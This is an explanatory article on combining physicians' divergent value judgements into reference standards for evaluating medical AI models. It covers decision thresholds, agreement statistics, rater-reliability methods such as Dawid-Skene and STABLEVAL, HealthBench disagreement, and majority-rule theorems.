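# Combining clinicians' conflicting value judgements into a population reference

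## Clinical value judgements and the idea of a population reference

A clinical value judgement is a judgement about how much one outcome or principle matters relative to another in a patient's care, such as a longer life against a more comfortable one, or a patient's refusal against the treatment that would save them. It differs from a judgement about what is true or likely, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Clinicians who agree on every fact of a case can still choose differently, because they weigh autonomy, benefit, harm, fairness and cost differently. Researchers now collect such choices from groups of clinicians and compare them with the choices of AI models. When the clinicians disagree, researchers must first decide how to summarise their choices. A population reference is a summary meant to represent a wider population.

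The disagreement arises even in ordinary decisions. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) gives the example of a primary care doctor who has one 30-minute slot tomorrow and two patients to see. One is a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol, who takes a drug for each. The other is a 72-year-old man with diabetes, who takes metformin and insulin. His HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, is 9.2 percent, well above the usual treatment targets. The doctor has to make a categorical decision, which means choosing one option from a short fixed list. Urgency probably favours the older man. So does cost to society, if seeing him now avoids an expensive hospital stay. A doctor who wants to do the most good overall, measured in years of life, might prefer the younger man.

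Some further facts would end the argument, since nearly every doctor would see the older man first if he had been vomiting since the morning. But suppose the doctors knew exactly how each patient would benefit from the slot. It would spare the older man a 2 percent chance of a hospital admission, or give the younger man three extra weeks of life on average. The doctors would still have to decide how many weeks of life a 2 percent chance of admission is worth, and further tests on the patients wouldn't help them decide that.

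Doctors also can't easily fix the weights in advance. Kohane notes that a two-week-old with heart valve disease typically goes ahead of a 50-year-old with the same condition, while a six-year-old with mildly abnormal blood fats would probably wait behind a 50-year-old with untreated abnormal blood fats. Youth raises priority much more in the first pair than in the second. The weight of each attribute depends on the others, and clinicians disagree about the weights anyway, so Kohane concludes that triage (deciding who receives care first) has no single gold standard, meaning a set of answers that everyone would accept as correct.

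### Separating probability from value

Decision analysis, which entered medicine in the 1950s, is a method for breaking such choices into parts. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) describe its central step as separating the probabilities of events from utilities, which are value judgements expressed as numbers. The simplest case is a choice between acting and not acting under uncertainty. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the decision threshold to clinical medicine in 1975, originally for the choice between treating and not treating. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends it to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care.

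Take a patient with chest pain whom a clinic doctor could send to the emergency department. Let p be the probability that the pain signals an emergency. Let r be the cost ratio: how many times worse the doctor counts a missed emergency than an unnecessary referral. If an unnecessary referral costs 1 unit, a missed emergency costs r units. Keeping the patient at the clinic then has an expected cost of p × r, and referring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. Referral is the better choice when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

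p > 1/(1 + r).

The treatment version in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* has the same form, where r is the net benefit of treating a sick patient divided by the net harm of treating a well one.

A doctor who counts the two errors as equally bad has r = 1 and refers above a probability of 50 percent. The threshold falls to 17 percent at r = 5 and 9 percent at r = 10. Suppose all three doctors agree that this patient has a 12 percent chance of an emergency. Only the doctor with r = 10 refers, though none of them has misread the evidence. A better test could make them agree by moving the probability to 3 percent, where none would refer, or to 80 percent, where all would. But as long as the probability stays between 9 and 50 percent, at least two of them will disagree, however accurate the estimate.

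The formula can also be used to calculate a cost ratio from a referral threshold. A doctor who starts referring at a probability of 5 percent has a cost ratio of (1 − 0.05)/0.05, or 19, even if the doctor has never thought in those terms. Ratios differ greatly in ordinary practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that clinicians may treat suspected malaria when the diagnosis is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, yet they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Research can establish how often an unnecessary referral leads to an invasive procedure, but not how many such procedures are as bad as one missed heart attack, so r always contains a value judgement, even when an analyst takes its inputs from published studies.

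### Four principles without a ranking

A single ratio works when the choice comes down to two kinds of error, but many clinical dilemmas involve more. Medical ethics commonly describes them using the four principles of principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularised in 1979. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) defines the principles roughly as follows. Autonomy means respecting a patient's right to make informed decisions, including refusing treatment. Beneficence means acting in the patient's best interest, and nonmaleficence means avoiding unnecessary harm. Justice means distributing resources fairly and ensuring equal treatment and access.

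In an interview with Boles (2026), *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans*, Kohane described a case in which autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence conflict. A woman with severe anorexia is vomiting and has worrying blood electrolytes, though her heart rate and ECG look normal. She refuses food and says she will eat tomorrow. Her doctors must decide whether to insert a feeding tube against her will. Autonomy is a reason not to, and beneficence is a reason to. Nonmaleficence supports both choices, since starvation harms her and force may too. Doctors in several parts of the world split about evenly when asked what to do.

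Principlism does not resolve the case because its four principles are *prima facie* obligations, each binding unless a stronger obligation outweighs it in the circumstances, and the framework does not rank them. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that this lack of ranking is deliberate. A doctor who puts the woman's refusal first and a doctor who puts her survival first are both applying the framework properly. The principles give an investigator headings under which to record the difference.

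### Values inside technical predictions

Value judgements also enter medicine through numbers that look purely technical. Yu and colleagues compare two boys whom an endocrinologist might treat with growth hormone. The first is eight years old, shorter than 97 percent of boys his age, and has a mutation in the growth-hormone gene. His hormone level after stimulation is below 2, and US practice counts anything above 10 as normal. Treating him is uncontroversial. The second is 14, has always been at the 10th percentile for height, and has no known cause for his short stature. His level peaks at 8, which counts as low in the US but normal in the many other countries that use a cutoff of 7.

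Experts could in principle agree on a cutoff, but Yu and colleagues argue that at least as much of the controversy comes from the trade-off between risk and benefit, and would remain. The endocrinologist may weigh two years of daily injections, with their rare adverse effects, against the likelihood of little or no gain in adult height. The boy may think that even a chance of 2 centimetres is worth it. His insurer and the drug's manufacturer have their own interests. Any recommendation a language model makes for or against treatment reflects some weighting of these views and interests, whether stated or not. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a researcher giving GPT-4 the same case in two prompts. The model recommended the hormone when told to answer as a pediatric endocrinologist, but produced a scientific rationale for refusing to pay when told to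 answer as an insurance representative.

The same thing happens in equations far simpler than a language model. Doctors use the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, to judge kidney function from a blood test, and the result affects who can receive a transplant. Its developers had to choose whose data to fit, how to measure accuracy, and which inputs to include. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for race, which made the estimate more accurate against direct measurement. Critics objected that the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility for transplants and that it treated race as biology. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance performance against equity. Yu and colleagues take the episode as evidence that choosing accuracy as the sole target is itself a value judgement. That seems right, because measuring the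 adjustment's effect on accuracy could not settle how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

### From a panel to a reference

Suppose 25 physicians read about the same patient in a psychiatric emergency, and each must decide whether to hold the patient involuntarily or discharge them. Both choices are defensible. Eighteen physicians choose to hold and seven to discharge. Together they form a panel, which is a group of raters whose decisions on the same cases someone wants to combine. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns those decisions into one collective result, and different rules produce different kinds of population reference.

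The result may be a single answer, such as the panel's "hold" under majority rule. If a researcher records that answer as though it were correct, it becomes a majority label. A model that recommends discharge then scores zero on the case, although seven of the 25 physicians would have agreed with it.

The population reference may instead be a vote distribution, with 72 percent for hold and 28 percent for discharge. This shows the size of the minority but not who was in it, so over many cases the distributions alone cannot show whether the same seven physicians dissent each time.

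The last form is a range, like the reference ranges that laboratories print beside blood results. It shows how much individuals in the panel ordinarily vary. For the single psychiatric case, the range might include both options. For the chest-pain decision, it might run from the lowest to the highest cost ratio among the physicians, or cover the middle 90% of them. Chandak and colleagues build this kind of range for the weights that physicians give the four principles, and check whether AI models fall inside it.

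Medicine already has population references for one sort of value judgement, how bad different states of health are. In a standard gamble, an interviewer asks a respondent to choose between a number of years in poor health for certain and a gamble with probability p of the same number of years in normal health and probability 1 − p of death. The interviewer varies p until the respondent has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.8, the poor state has a utility of 0.8, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for normal health. Since questioning every patient this way takes too long, researchers survey a random sample of the population and apply the resulting scores widely. Yu and colleagues caution that an individual's utility may differ from the group's, which raises a problem of autonomy whenever a clinician applies the group's figure to that individual. A reference built from clinicians' votes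 has the same problem, and in addition the voters are usually not the patients.

### Measuring disagreement

Two statistics describe how far raters disagree. Kappa measures agreement over a set of cases and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and less than 0 for agreement worse than chance. If two physicians agree on 70 of 100 cases, and each chooses the first option half the time, chance would give 50 percent agreement and kappa is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. If each chooses the first option 80 percent of the time, chance agreement rises to 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 70 agreements give a kappa of only 0.06.

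Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a whole panel by counting the pairs of members who agree. In an 18 to 7 split, 174 of the 300 pairs of physicians agree, or 58 percent. A panel that split 18 to 7 on every case, with the two options equally popular overall, would have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16. Chandak and colleagues surveyed 25 physicians on 50 dilemmas and found a kappa of 0.244. If the options were equally popular there too, pairs of physicians agreed about 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent expected from coin flips. The researchers chose the dilemmas to be divisive, so the figure is weak evidence of how much physicians agree in routine care.

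Binary entropy applies to one case at a time. If a share q of the panel chooses the first option, the entropy is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

Entropy, H, is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits in half. For a split of 18 to 7, q is 0.72 and H is about 0.86, which is much closer to the value for an even split than "72 percent" might suggest. The median H across Chandak and colleagues' 50 dilemmas was also about 0.86, and the middle half of their cases ran from 0.53 to 0.94, equivalent to splits of 22 to 3 and 16 to 9. Neither kappa nor entropy shows why the raters disagree. A panel divided over values can have the same kappa and entropy as a panel in which seven people misread the vignette.

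### The demand for a reference

Interest in such references has grown because language models already give medical advice. Yousry (2026) reports in *Can AI humanize medicine?* that millions of Americans ask chatbots for it, and Kohane told an audience at Mount Sinai in December 2025 that many doctors use AI tools without any oversight from their health systems. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, but Kohane argued to Boles that an organisation adopting AI typically picks one model, and that each model leans consistently, some towards autonomy and others towards beneficence or justice. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that Kohane, the lawyer Susan Wolf and co-authors have proposed labels disclosing the values built into clinical AI tools. Labelling a tool "pro-autonomy" means little without specifying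 the people it is being compared with.

Kohane founded the Human Values Project, an international initiative led from Harvard Medical School, to gather data of this sort. It examines how models respond to ethical dilemmas in medicine, both by default and after attempts to align them with particular preferences. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) starts from triage and proposes a Clinical Decision Dynamics Study as one of the project's main components. The study would collect decisions from both lay people and professionals in many clinical contexts. Planned test settings for models include rural India and cities in China and the United States. Kohane expects that developers can and should tune models to local differences.

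The study would record both descriptive decisions, meaning what people actually choose, and normative ones, meaning what they think one ought to choose. The two can differ for the same physician. A physician who discharges the psychiatric patient because the ward has no free bed may still believe that holding the patient would have been right. A reference built from descriptive decisions would reflect the bed shortage, and a model trained on it could recommend discharge even in a hospital that has free beds.

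## When disagreement is error and when it is a difference in values

A researcher who records a panel's majority answer as correct treats each vote as an estimate, like a reading from an imperfect instrument. Any one reading may be off, but several together usually come closer to the true value. This is reasonable for many clinical questions. Whether a biopsy contains cancer does not depend on who looks at it, and a pathologist who disagrees with 24 colleagues has probably made a mistake. It is less clear what physicians are estimating when 18 would hold the psychiatric patient and seven would discharge them.

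### Votes as estimates

The standard argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options and has three premises:

- One option is correct, whatever the voters choose.
- Each voter is more likely than not to choose it, with the same probability for everyone.
- The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely.

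Under these premises, the probability of a correct majority rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each of 25 physicians is right 60 percent of the time, the probability that at least 13 are right is

Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), summed from k = 13 to 25,

which comes to about 85 percent. Five such physicians would reach 68 percent and 101 would reach 98 percent. But if each physician is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 15 percent of the time, and a larger panel does even worse.

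Suppose two options start out equally likely to be correct, and each physician independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. A vote of 18 to 7 then favours the majority's answer by (0.6/0.4)^11, or about 86 to 1, which is a probability of 99 percent. If each physician has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the same vote makes the minority's answer 99 percent likely to be correct. The vote alone doesn't show how accurate the physicians are. For a biopsy, a researcher could check their accuracy on earlier cases in which surgery revealed the answer.

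Physicians' judgements can easily fail to be independent, even when the physicians don't confer. *Jury Theorems* (2021), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, lists shared evidence and shared ways of thinking among the causes that lead voters to the same mistake. Suppose the triage notes are sound in three quarters of cases, where each physician is right 70 percent of the time, and misleading in the rest, where each is right 30 percent of the time. Each physician is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but a majority of 25 is now right in only 74 percent of cases. No panel of any size can exceed 75 percent, because a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong when the notes are misleading.

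Theorists have relaxed some of the premises. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), voters may differ in ability and the majority will still approach certainty of being correct, provided the voters' average competence exceeds one half and their errors are independent. Even an average above one half is a strong assumption. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that misleading evidence can make people more likely to err in one direction than the other.

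All these versions keep the first premise, which fails in a value dilemma. If the 25 physicians agree on the psychiatric patient's diagnosis, the risk of self-harm and the effects of a night on a locked ward, no later finding could show that the 18 were right and the seven wrong. The other two premises also lose their meaning, because if neither option is correct, nobody can be 60 percent likely to pick the correct one or make independent errors about it.

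The theorem can apply to moral questions if they have correct answers. *Jury Theorems* notes that a society can construct the standard for a correct answer, as long as the standard exists before the vote. A law that settled when a hospital may hold a patient would be such a standard, and a physician who misapplied it would be in error. But law and professional guidance leave the dilemma open, so it has two defensible answers. Someone who defends the majority label by appealing to a deeper moral fact would still need a reason to think that physicians get it right more than half the time, and there are no past cases with known answers to check them against.

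Another reply changes what the vote estimates. In some jury theorems, each voter looks for a different answer, such as the option that best serves that voter's own interests or values. A tired physician can get this wrong by choosing to discharge when, after an hour's reflection, they would have favoured holding. Under suitable assumptions, a majority vote then tends to find the option that is right by most voters' own standards. The panel's "hold" can therefore be correct about which option fits most of the physicians' values. That would not make the seven wrong, because their own standards may favour discharge.

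### Estimating each rater's reliability

Condorcet's theorem assumes that every voter is equally competent, which is rarely true of clinicians. If researchers knew how often each clinician was right, they could give the better ones more weight. A vote from a physician who is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is correct by 9, while a vote from one who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies them by 1.5. It therefore takes six of the weaker physicians to outvote the stronger one. A physician who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is right less often gets negative weight, so that physician's vote for an option counts against it.

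Measuring accuracy seems to require the correct answers, which the researchers wanted to find. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a way to estimate both at once, designed for errors in patient records when the patient's true response is unavailable.

The method assumes that each case i has a hidden true label, written z. Each rater r has an error table, π_r[c, o], which gives the probability that the rater chooses option o when the true label is c. A careful rater has high numbers on the diagonal, where o equals c. A rater who often mistakes the second option for the first has a high number in that cell. Estimation then alternates between labels and tables:

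1. Take the majority answer in each case as a provisional true label.
2. Count how often each rater chose each option under each provisional label. The resulting proportions fill in the error tables. Count also the share of cases with each label, μ_c.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label in each case from the error tables. The probability of label c is proportional to μ_c multiplied by π_r[c, y_ir] for every rater r, where y_ir is that rater's vote.
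4. Return to step 2, using these probabilities as fractional counts, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this alternation expectation–maximisation, or EM. It can work very well when a true hidden label exists. *BayesPath* (2026) applies an adapted version to an AI system that identifies tissue on microscope slides. EM identified the system's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle, using only the system's repeated votes. The researchers could confirm this because they knew which organ each slide came from.

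*STABLEVAL*, a recent method in the same family, evaluates AI systems from human ratings. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) argue that counting raters' votes equally makes the results fragile, because raters differ in expertise and strictness, and some may be careless or hostile. If a single vote decides a majority label, removing one rater can flip the label and perhaps change which AI system ranks first. STABLEVAL estimates an error table for each rater, as Dawid and Skene's method does, but then gives each response credit equal to its estimated probability of being correct instead of assigning it a single label. A response with an estimated 70 percent probability of being correct receives 0.7 out of 1.

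The evidence for the approach is respectable. In simulations with up to 40 percent hostile raters, the error in majority-vote scores rose sharply. Dawid and Skene's method had the lowest error throughout, with STABLEVAL slightly behind, although every method ranked the systems correctly more than 98.8 percent of the time. The researchers also tested the methods on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of six language models' answers in which raters were unanimous only 16.6 percent of the time. STABLEVAL's rankings changed least there when the researchers dropped raters at random, but simple majority voting was slightly steadier on a small set of medical evidence summaries. The researchers had set the true answers in the simulations, so a low error there means that the method recovered answers that existed.

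### Two blocs of physicians

The same calculation gives a strange result when the raters differ in their values. Suppose the 25 physicians judge 50 cases in which they must either override a patient's refusal or respect it. Eighteen always put the patient's welfare first and override the refusal, while seven always respect the refusal, so every case splits 18 to 7. The questionnaire lists the welfare option as A in half the cases and B in the other half.

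The majority vote makes the welfare option the provisional true label in all 50 cases. Each of the 18 clinicians therefore matches the true label in every case, and each of the seven matches it in none. The error tables for the seven show them choosing B whenever A is correct and A whenever B is correct. Step 3 recalculates the labels from the error tables and gives the welfare option a probability of 1 in every case. The next round changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

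The seven physicians who voted to respect the refusals applied one principle consistently, but the method assigned them an accuracy of zero. Because a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, the method counts each of their votes as evidence for overriding the refusal. It therefore treats the 18 to 7 split as if all 25 physicians had voted to override.

If the method started from the opposite labels, it would find seven perfect raters and 18 who are always wrong. This solution fits the votes as well as the original one, which the method reaches only because it starts with the majority. Some versions also assume that raters are mostly right. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combines labels from two language models, makes this assumption and also anchors its estimates with 400 human annotations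 that it treats as a gold standard. Researchers could not assemble such a set for the 50 dilemmas without first deciding which bloc was right.

STABLEVAL's partial credit does not prevent this, because its estimated probabilities are almost 0 or 1. An AI model that always respected refusals would therefore score close to zero. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such methods, if misapplied, could obscure genuine minority perspectives. Their proof that rankings become stable as cases accumulate assumes that the underlying model of truth and error is correct. If a researcher drew five of the 25 physicians at random, there would be about an 11 percent chance of including at least three of the seven, and the method would then reverse all 50 answers. Adding cases would not correct this, because the blocs would split the same way on each one.

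Real panels divide less neatly, but a milder form of the problem remains. If the seven agreed with everyone else on 35 cases and dissented only on the 15 where refusal mattered most, their estimated accuracy would be 70 percent. Their votes would then count for less than their colleagues' in every case, including the 15 on which they differ.

### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the variation in professional judgement into several kinds of noise. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies these categories to medicine. Level noise is variation between raters' averages, as when one psychiatrist holds 60 percent of patients and another holds 40 percent of similar ones. Pattern noise is variation in how raters respond to particular cases. Two psychiatrists judging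 the same patients may each hold half of them, but not the same half. Some of this variation is stable, meaning that each psychiatrist would respond the same way again. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing causes such as fatigue or a clinic running late.

The term "noise" implies that variation is unwanted, which is disputed for value judgements. A doctor with a cost ratio of 10 refers more chest-pain patients than one with a ratio of 1, and an analyst would record the difference as level noise. A doctor who gives refusals unusual weight only when the patient is old would contribute stable pattern noise. Occasion noise is harder to defend as an expression of values, because few physicians would say that a patient's liberty should depend on how late the clinic is running.

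Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, used these categories to analyse physicians' judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's dataset for evaluating medical answers from language models. In the part they studied, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether a model's response met a stated criterion, such as one about emergency referral. Each case combined a conversation, a response and a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases.

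The researchers then divided the variance in the "met" and "not met" labels among its sources. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4 percent and the criterion, or rubric, for 15.8 percent. Neither explained the remaining 81.8 percent. The researchers found no pair of medical specialties that differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed.

The figure of 2.4 percent measures only level noise, or how readily each physician marks a criterion as met, so it doesn't show that physicians' personal values hardly matter. In the example of the two blocs, the blocs disagree about every patient, but every physician chooses option A in half the cases. The same analysis would therefore attribute none of the variance to the physician and leave all of it in the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas also report that when they add a term for how each physician treats each criterion, it accounts for about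 half of the criterion's share. That would be roughly 8 percent of the variance, which could reflect differing values or just differing readings of the wording.

The residual also includes differences between good and bad responses on which the physicians agreed, because the analysis has no term for the individual case. The published figures allow a rough estimate of their size. Two physicians judging the same case disagree about 22 percent of the time, which corresponds to a variance within cases of 0.11, half the disagreement rate. About 0.004 of this is level noise, which leaves about 0.106 in the residual. The total residual is 0.148, so around 0.042 of it, or over a quarter, comes from differences between cases rather than between physicians.

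The residual mixes stable pattern noise with occasion noise, and the data cannot separate them. No physician judged the same case twice, and 94.1 percent of cases had exactly two graders, so a disputed case was nearly always a tie. If one physician marks an emergency-referral criterion as met and another does not, the residual would be the same whether they weigh a missed emergency differently or one of them skipped a line.

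A further analysis used labels that other physicians had assigned by consensus to some of the conversations. The labels distinguished uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing, from medical ambiguity. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases with reducible uncertainty, 13.4 percent of cases with only medical ambiguity, and 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty. Compared with no uncertainty, the odds ratios for disagreement were 2.55 for reducible uncertainty and 1.01 for medical ambiguity alone. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that gaps in information contribute more to disagreement than medical ambiguity, but the labels explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

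This is good evidence that clearer cases would reduce disagreement, but weaker evidence that the disagreement was error. Medical ambiguity is different from a conflict of values, since physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is inconclusive and that a good response should tell the patient so. But missing information can expose differences in values. If a message about chest pain omits the patient's age and history, the probability of an emergency may fall between two doctors' referral thresholds. Supplying those facts could make the doctors agree without bringing their cost ratios any closer together.

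### Separating values from noise

Having physicians rate the same case twice would isolate occasion noise. If it were the only source of disagreement, physicians would differ from their own earlier answers as often as from their colleagues' answers. Pathologists come close to this when diagnosing atypia, a difficult diagnosis in which breast cells look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous. Borgohain and Mariathas cite studies in which pathologists' concordance on atypia was only 48 percent, and in which a pathologist who reread the same atypia slide repeated the diagnosis 53 percent of the time. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement arises because individual pathologists are inconsistent.

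Treatment decisions can also be unstable. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons gave opinions on the same situations at different times. In 12 of 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers reversed.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people change their answers when a choice depends openly on values. Participants recruited online chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them recurred twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6 to 20 percent of the time. They changed more when several features favoured each patient.

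Suppose all 25 physicians had the same settled view of the psychiatric case, and each departed from it 6 percent of the time. On average, 1.5 would dissent. If each departed from it 20 percent of the time, the average would be five, and about 22 percent of panels would have at least seven dissenters. A single vote of 18 to 7 could therefore arise without any lasting difference between the physicians. If the same seven dissented in case after case, instability could not plausibly explain the split.

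An answer that changes over time can also reflect a change in values rather than an error. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Someone who decides on reflection that past crimes should not affect who gets a kidney has changed their values, and averaging their old and new answers would misrepresent those values.

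Stable answers have the opposite problem, because people can be consistently mistaken. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that rater i gives to case j on trial t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the true label, β_j is error due to the difficulty of the case, ρ_i is the rater's lasting tendency and σ_ijt is variation from one trial to the next. In one of their illustrations, a rater without medical expertise twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. Repetition separates σ from the other terms but cannot show whether a lasting difference is an error. Chew and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which the true label may differ from one rater to another, and offer a statistical test of which version better fits a given task. For the seven physicians, the first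 version would record a bias and the second a different standard.

Researchers can help separate error from a difference in values by giving the same physicians more information and asking them again. A physician who discharged the psychiatric patient because they missed a recent overdose in the notes will probably change their answer, while one who knew about the overdose but thought the patient's refusal outweighed it probably won't. The test reveals values only if the decision is still difficult once physicians have the new facts. Telling every physician that the chest-pain patient has a 12 percent chance of an emergency would keep the decision difficult, and asking each one separately for a probability and a cost ratio would show whether they had accepted the figure.

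Researchers can also ask for reasons. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErrNLI, a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in a sentence. In a second round, each judged whether every explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. Labels whose explanations failed this check were likely errors, while differing labels with sound explanations likely reflected real differences in interpretation. Physicians on a panel could check each other's reasons, and their own, in the same way. If one gave "he has no history of self-harm" as a reason to discharge a patient, it would fail the check if the notes recorded an overdose. But a physician who would hold the patient could still accept "he understands the risk and has refused" as a reason to discharge.

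Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of what produced a choice. Keswani and colleagues found that participants' accounts of their priorities differed from the priorities inferred from their decisions. Even consistent explanations are inconclusive, since *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that annotators also have lasting habits of wording, such as how often they quote the text or use negation. A physician who cites autonomy every time might have discharged some of those patients because the ward was full.

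## Combining votes on a single case

Suppose a researcher has ruled out misread notes and passing moods, and the 25 physicians still split 18 to 7 over the psychiatric patient. The researcher then has to defend a rule for combining the votes by how it treats the physicians and the options, not by how often it gives the correct answer. The mathematician Kenneth May published the best-known defence of this kind in 1952, for choices between two options.

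### Two options

Each physician votes to hold, votes to discharge or abstains, and the result is hold, discharge or a tie. May proved that majority rule is the only aggregation rule that meets four conditions:

- Every possible set of votes produces exactly one of the three results.
- If two physicians exchange votes, the result stays the same (anonymity).
- If every vote to hold becomes a vote to discharge and the reverse, the result reverses too, and a tie remains a tie (neutrality).
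- If the result is hold or a tie, and one physician then moves towards hold, the result is hold (positive responsiveness). The same goes for discharge.

The lecture slides *May's Theorem* give a short proof. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose 12 physicians vote to hold, 12 vote to discharge and one abstains, and the result is hold. If every vote is reversed, the count is still 12 to 12, so the result must still be hold, but neutrality requires it to change to discharge. The same contradiction rules out discharge as the original result, so the result must be a tie. If the abstaining physician then votes to hold, positive responsiveness makes hold the winner at 13 to 12, and hold still wins as more physicians switch to it, up to 25 to 0. By neutrality, discharge also wins whenever it has more votes.

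Dropping any one condition allows other rules. Counting the senior psychiatrist's vote twice breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority before the hospital may hold a patient breaks neutrality. Declaring a tie unless everyone agrees breaks positive responsiveness.

The theorem is a good argument for majority rule when the physicians and the options both deserve equal treatment. But someone who thinks that locking a person up needs a stronger case than letting them go has a reason to reject neutrality between the options and require a two-thirds vote to hold. An 18 to 7 vote to hold passes both tests, but a 15 to 10 vote leads to a hold under majority rule and discharge under the two-thirds rule. May's theorem can't settle which rule to use, because whether liberty deserves this protection is itself a value judgement.

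Majority rule also doesn't measure how strongly each physician cares. Perhaps the 18 physicians slightly prefer to hold the patient, while the seven think that holding him would be seriously wrong. If each of the 18 would lose 1 unit if the decision went against them, and each of the seven would lose 5, discharge has the smaller total loss, at 18 units against 35. But these losses are hard to measure. A researcher can find out which of two options a person prefers by offering the choice, but the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that there is no reliable way to find out how strongly they prefer it. Cost ratios don't solve this, because they compare two errors for one physician and don't show whether either error matters more to that physician than to a colleague.

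A majority label also omits the size of the majority, so 13 to 12 and 25 to 0 are both recorded as "hold", even though the narrower result is much more likely to reverse in a second vote. If each of the 25 physicians had an independent 10 percent chance of switching, which is within the range that Keswani and colleagues found for kidney allocation, a 13 to 12 majority would reverse about 39 percent of the time, and an 18 to 7 majority less than 1 percent of the time.

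### Three ordered options

Suppose the 25 physicians are deciding what to do about a patient with chest pain. Ten would send the patient to the emergency department, eight would arrange a clinic visit within two days, and seven would let the patient stay at home. Under plurality rule, the option with the most votes wins, so the patient goes to the emergency department, which received 40 percent of the votes.

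*A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2005) extends May's theorem to defend plurality rule when ballots contain limited information about preferences. If each physician may name only one option, nobody can tell what the seven who chose home think of the clinic. The defence is weaker if a researcher could easily have asked them.

These options can be ordered by urgency, which suggests using the median instead. With the physicians ordered from the least to the most urgent choice, the first seven choose home, the next eight choose the clinic and the last ten choose the emergency department. The median is the 13th physician's choice, the clinic. Unlike an average, the median doesn't require anyone to decide whether the clinic is exactly halfway between home and the emergency department.

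The clinic also wins both head-to-head votes if the physicians' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed along a line, in the same order for everyone, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. With three options, nobody then ranks the middle one, here the clinic, last. The seven who favour home therefore prefer the clinic to the emergency department, so the clinic beats the emergency department 15 to 10. The ten who favour the emergency department prefer the clinic to home, so the clinic beats home 18 to 7.

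The vote between home and the emergency department depends on how the eight clinicians who favour the clinic rank the other two options. If no more than two of them rank the emergency department second, it loses to home by at least 13 to 12. Plurality rule would then have selected the emergency department even though it loses to each of the other options in a two-way vote.

*May's theorem in one dimension* shows a further advantage of majority rule in this setting. If preferences are single-peaked and nobody is indifferent between options, head-to-head majority voting among an odd number of people always produces a consistent order. For example, if the clinic beats home and home beats the emergency department, the clinic also beats the emergency department. Majority rule is the only rule that does this while satisfying anonymity, neutrality and the requirement that unanimous preferences prevail.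 Dasgupta and Maskin obtain a related result with a condition against strategic voting. If any rule meets their conditions on a given set of possible preferences, majority rule is the only one that does.

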